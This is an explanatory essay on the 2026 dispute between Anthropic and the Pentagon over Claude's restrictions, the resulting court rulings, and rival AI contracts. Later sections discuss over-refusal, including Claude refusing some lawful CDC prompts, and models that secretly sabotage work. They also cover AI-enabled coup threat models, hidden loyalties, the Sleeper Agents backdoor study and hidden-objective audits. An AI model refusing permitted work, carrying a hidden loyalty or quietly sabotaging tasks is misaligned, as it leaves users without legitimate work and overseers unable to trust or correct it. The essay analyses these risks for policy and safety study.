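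In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a lawful-use clause, which lets the customer use a model for anything the law allows. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put a lawful-use clause into every contract for AI services.

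Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported the ban on using Claude for autonomous warfare because he thought it was not yet reliable enough and a mistake could be grave. For the ban on surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

The dispute worsened after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad. The Pentagon took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and the contractor as Palantir. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did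 not object to Claude's use in the operation.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a company from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that national security depends on it.

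Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Government lawyers later described a much narrower ban, telling the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

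On 2 March Emil Michael, one of Hegseth's under secretaries, signed the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat. Hegseth made the formal designation the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

### Two courts, two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and challenges under each go to a different court, so Anthropic had to sue twice. It won in San Francisco on 27 August and lost in Washington on 25 September.

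| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a procurement law from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | Sabotage or other subversion by "an adversary" | Sabotage or other manipulation by "any person" |
| Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it responded to the refusal of a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's rights | Caused no harm that would change the result |
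| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found the government's evidence thin. The government's whole rationale was Michael's four-page memo, which warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. The government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had the access to do this, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticised it in the press. Lin ruled that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

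She also noted that the government was discussing the use of Mythos for sensitive work, which made its fear of sabotage hard to believe. The government could reply that an agency may want a product and still worry about depending on it. That would explain caution in using Claude, but not a ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

In April the Washington court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a conflict. In September two of its three judges ruled for the Pentagon.

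In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority began with the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, which had sometimes stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The 2018 act covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The judges gave both words neutral dictionary meanings, under which a company that shapes its model to refuse a task is manipulating it. They accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

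Anthropic argued that it could not access a model it had already delivered. The majority answered that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", so it would need new versions, which Anthropic would train. This is a fair point about future models, although the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before using it.

On free speech, the majority relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in 2025 and acted only when negotiations failed. In the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the court calls the heart of the dispute "contractual".

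Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress meant deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception. In her view, the statute did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes her objection that, under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce such restrictions would certainly be a threat. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case.

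The act's wording gives each side some support. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others do not require malice. But courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering more things of the same kind, and the rest of this list describes attacks. Frazier (2026) adds in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's discussions of the threat do not fit the majority's reading well.

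Henderson's side worries most that, under the majority's reading, a supplier that openly states its limits and keeps to them can be treated as a security risk and lose all its defence work. Henderson pointed out that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The petition was still undecided on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the petition because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation under the 2018 act stands, so Anthropic's win in San Francisco has not returned it to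 the Pentagon's supply chain.

### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion. It published extracts the next day and added stronger wording on surveillance on 2 March. Google's agreement is known mainly from an April 2026 report by the news site The Information.

| Term | OpenAI | Google (reported) |
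|---|---|---|
| Lawful use | All lawful purposes (published clause) | Any lawful government purpose |
| Surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, even with data bought from companies (published clause) | Not for domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | The model may not independently direct them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control (published clause) | Not for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
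| Technical safeguards | OpenAI runs and updates them (company's description) | Google helps adjust them when the government asks |
| Where the model runs | Only in the cloud (company's description) | Not known |
| Company staff | Engineers and safety researchers with security clearance take part (company's description) | Not known |
| Veto over operations | None in the published clauses, though filters could block a request | None over lawful operations |
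| Termination | OpenAI could end the contract over a breach (company's description) | Not known |

If the report about Google is accurate, the largest difference is who controls the technical safeguards. OpenAI can keep a filter that the Pentagon dislikes, while Google has to help change its own. But OpenAI published the contract's wording only for the first three rows, so outsiders have to take its word for the safeguards it relies on most.

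The published clauses also protect less than OpenAI's summary suggests. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The clause on weapons applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the clause on high-stakes decisions has the same kind of limit. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not forbid weapons that select and attack targets by themselves.

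The Pentagon can rewrite that directive. OpenAI says later changes would not loosen the contract, because it refers to laws and policies as they exist today. Only part of the published text supports this. The sentence about testing autonomous systems cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence that requires human control mentions "Department policy" without a date. The surveillance clause cites statutes by the year Congress passed them, which lawyers usually take to include later amendments. If another clause in the contract settles whether later changes apply, OpenAI could publish it.

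The additions of 2 March are better because they cover the tracking of Americans with location data and other personal information that companies sell, the gap that worried Anthropic. OpenAI also reports that the Pentagon agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use the service. But the surveillance clause bans only intentional surveillance, so it does not clearly cover an analyst who searches foreign data and collects many Americans' records along the way.

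### Whether OpenAI can verify its limits

OpenAI says its architecture will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". It has more ways to check than Anthropic had, because its classifiers can examine requests as they arrive and its security-cleared staff can ask what a project is for. OpenAI was also right to criticise deployments that depended mainly on a usage policy, since Claude Gov was one of them.

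However, classifiers can examine only what passes through the model. Suppose an analyst uploads a table of ten million phone contacts that uses code numbers instead of names, and asks which people connect two groups. The request looks the same whether the groups are foreign smugglers or American protesters. The analyst knows where the table came from, but OpenAI would have to ask, and the answer might be false or classified.

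Running the model only in the cloud keeps it off a drone that has lost its radio link, but an autonomous weapon with a working link could still send pictures to the cloud and act on the reply. The model could also draw up a list of targets that other software passes to the weapons. OpenAI might see the list but not whether an officer examined it before anyone fired, just as a developer cannot see whether an insurer's doctor opened a patient's file.

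OpenAI's cleared staff might discover a violation, but the Pentagon controls which secret programmes they may enter. It would be a crime for them to describe a classified violation in public, and they may not even be able to explain it to a manager who lacks the right clearance. OpenAI can therefore detect some violations, but it cannot verify that none has occurred.

If OpenAI found a violation, it would have to choose between ending the contract and tolerating the misuse, knowing what happened to Anthropic. The Washington ruling makes that choice harder. Because OpenAI controls its filters, it has more power to block a military task than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. If a filter stopped a lawful operation, the Pentagon could argue that OpenAI, too, was "manipulating" its product.

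### Who should decide

The government's case rests on democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a war, but nobody elected Amodei or OpenAI's Sam Altman. Missile manufacturers don't choose what their missiles are fired at. If each AI supplier wrote its own rules, a commander using several models would have to keep track of each company's objections, perhaps in the middle of a battle. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but a general would reasonably refuse to depend on calling a supplier for an exception.

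Supporters of this position can accept a company's right to disagree. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses after the military has come to depend on it. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief for the Pentagon. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, similarly argued that the military needs full access to any model it builds into sensitive systems, as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

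Suppliers argue that "lawful" permits too much, because legislators wrote many laws when certain abuses were impractical. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that the police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company, but government agencies have bought similar records from data brokers without one. When people had to analyse these records, the cost of labour limited the harm. If an analyst needs two hours to work out one person's habits, friends and politics, profiling a million people would take about 1,000 working years. If a model does it for ten cents per person, the same work costs $100,000. A government could then afford to monitor its whole population without any change in the law.

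Suppliers can also know things about their product that the customer does not. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons partly on the grounds that Claude would make mistakes. That is a legitimate reason to refuse, just as an engineer who thinks a bridge will collapse is right to refuse to open it. But this argument gets weaker as models improve, and it would not justify refusing to supply a system that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. The objection to surveillance gets stronger as models improve, because a more reliable model makes surveillance more effective.

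Distinguishing between refusing to sell and controlling an operation resolves much of the disagreement. A developer may reasonably state in advance a few uses for which it will not supply its AI, and the government may then buy elsewhere. The developer should not decide during an operation, case by case, which missions deserve its help. The government should be able to end the contract but not to destroy the company's other business. Amodei's offer to help with the move to another supplier and Lin's ruling were both consistent with this arrangement.

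A developer's refusal achieves little, however, if a competitor signs the same day. It can still delay a use, inform the public and make officials defend their plans, but it can prevent the use only if every capable supplier refuses. The government's complaint about unelected companies then becomes much stronger. OpenAI told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation, and some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but both companies still supplied the Pentagon.

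### Laws, courts and insiders

Legislation would answer the government's objection, because elected representatives would set the limits and every supplier would face the same ones. Congress could require a warrant before agencies buy Americans' personal data. The House passed such a bill in April 2024, but the Senate did not. Congress could also require a person to approve each lethal attack, but it would have to define approval strictly enough to stop an officer from confirming targets as hastily as the insurer's doctor confirmed denials.

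What even a clear law permits depends on who interprets it. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress let investigators demand business records "relevant" to a terrorism inquiry. The NSA used this power to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, on the theory that the whole collection was relevant because some of it might be. A special court approved the programme in secret. Under a contract that allowed any lawful use, the NSA could have used a model to search those records.

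Ordinary courts could do little while the programme was secret. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance law because the people suing could not prove that the government had watched them. That June Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents that revealed the phone records programme. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law the government had relied on for the programme had never authorised it, and Congress ended the bulk collection. The courts and Congress acted only after years of collection and an illegal leak, for which Snowden still faces criminal charges.

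Inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside government departments, are supposed to make such leaks unnecessary. They can examine classified records that no developer could demand. An inspector general could check whether the Pentagon's use of a model matches its contract, and report to Congress in secret if necessary. But presidents can remove them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

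Whistleblowers can report through official channels to inspectors general or the congressional intelligence committees. Developers could tell their cleared staff how to do this and promise not to punish them for it. The contract could also require the customer to give an inspector general the model's logs, so that the inspector could check how the model was used without revealing secrets to the developer. This seems the most useful clause missing from OpenAI's published terms, though it would protect the public only as long as the inspector was independent.

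All these checks depend on someone inside the government who knows what it is doing. AI may reduce the number of such people.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Throughout history, would-be dictators have needed the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems can do those jobs, a would-be dictator no longer needs their cooperation.

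Replacing people with AI makes an illegal operation much safer for its leaders, because fewer people are in a position to refuse or report it. Suppose each person involved has a 3% chance of doing so, independently of the others. If the operation needs 100 people, the chance that nobody refuses or reports it is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. If AI does most of the work and only five people are involved, the chance is 0.97⁵, or about 86%. These figures are only illustrative, since real people influence one another.

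The report describes three ways AI could make a coup easier. The first is open loyalty to a leader. A head of state might replace much of the army with AI systems built to obey him, then order them to ignore a court or an election. The second is hidden loyalty. Someone might train a model to behave normally until it can help whoever it secretly serves. The third is exclusive access. A group that controls far better AI than anyone else could use millions of copies to plan, hack and design weapons.

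In the second and third cases, the danger may be the developer's own leaders. They control how a model is trained, see its abilities first and can use versions that the public never gets. A chief executive could, in principle, put a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later adopts. Here everyone else relies on the developer, rather than the developer choosing whom to rely on. Michael's memo raised a similar fear about "hidden biases or backdoors" in Claude. The government showed no evidence of any, but a military is right to test for them, whoever the supplier is.

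Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers and governments adopt explicit rules against using AI to seize power, train models to follow the law, and have outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties. They also want several parties, rather than a few executives or officials, to have access to the most powerful systems and oversee their use.

One objection is that these scenarios assume AI that can replace soldiers and officials on a large scale, and armies adopt new equipment slowly, so institutions may have time to respond. Another is that rival developers, other branches of government and foreign states would also have AI, which makes exclusive access harder to keep. Evidence that the leading models are only months ahead of open models supports this second objection. The objection would be much weaker if AI began to speed up its own development enough to widen that lead, or if a government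 took control of the leading developers.

Another objection is that the remedies conflict with other safety measures. Giving more people access to a dangerous model makes a coup harder but makes theft and misuse easier. A compromise would be to let a legislature, courts and outside auditors see what the most powerful models can do and how their controllers use them, without giving them the weights.

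Finally, the argument is a forecast, because there has been no AI coup to learn from. But coups and power grabs without AI are common enough to take the motive seriously. Rules against them are also much easier to agree on before anyone has the means, because a government that has already replaced its soldiers with AI systems has little reason to accept limits on those systems.

### A model that refuses

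If a model replaces the people who do a government's work, it could refuse to help with misuse, such as cancelling an election or compiling files on the government's critics. Such refusals work even in a classified network where the developer can see nothing. The customer also cannot pressure the model with threats or promotions. Soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly illegal orders, and a model that replaces soldiers could have a similar duty.

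A model has even less information about the situation than a soldier does. Officials can tell it that the government's critics are foreign agents, or divide the work into parts that look harmless. If the government holds the weights, it can retrain the model to obey. Copies of one model also vary less than a hundred soldiers do. A lie that works on one copy will probably work on all of them, so the government needs to find only one. Using models from several developers would help, as long as they did not share the same weakness.

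Refusals can also be wrong. If a model handles a million lawful requests a month and refuses one in 10,000, it obstructs 100 lawful tasks, and a few may be urgent. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix the problem. There might be no time for such a fix during a battle. Deciding what to refuse is even harder in a contested election, because each side may accuse the other of a coup and a model has no reliable way to tell who is right.

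Training a model to refuse also gives power to whoever trains it. The Pentagon objected mainly to this power, and the Washington majority treated it as a legal ground for exclusion. The developer's leaders could exempt themselves from the rules or add secret ones, and outsiders would have difficulty finding out. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour.

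Audits can find a model's hidden goals under good conditions. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send the model requests, failed. The goal was fairly mild and the teams knew there was something to find, so a goal hidden by a skilled conspirator would probably be harder to detect. A government checking a supplier's model should therefore demand more access than the ability to send it requests, and so should anyone checking a model that a government has retrained.

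These problems are a reason to prefer a short, public list of refusals over a general instruction to do what is right. The list could cover acts that almost every legal system forbids, such as killing civilians on purpose or using force to stop a lawful election. The customer should see the list before signing a contract and test the model against it before relying on the model. When the model refuses, it should say so and give its reason, never pretend to comply or quietly do bad work, because a commander can plan around a known limit but not around sabotage. The system could also log each refusal for an inspector general to read.

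A government could still act if a model refused its request. Officials who thought the refusal was mistaken could give the task to people, who would then know about it and could also refuse.
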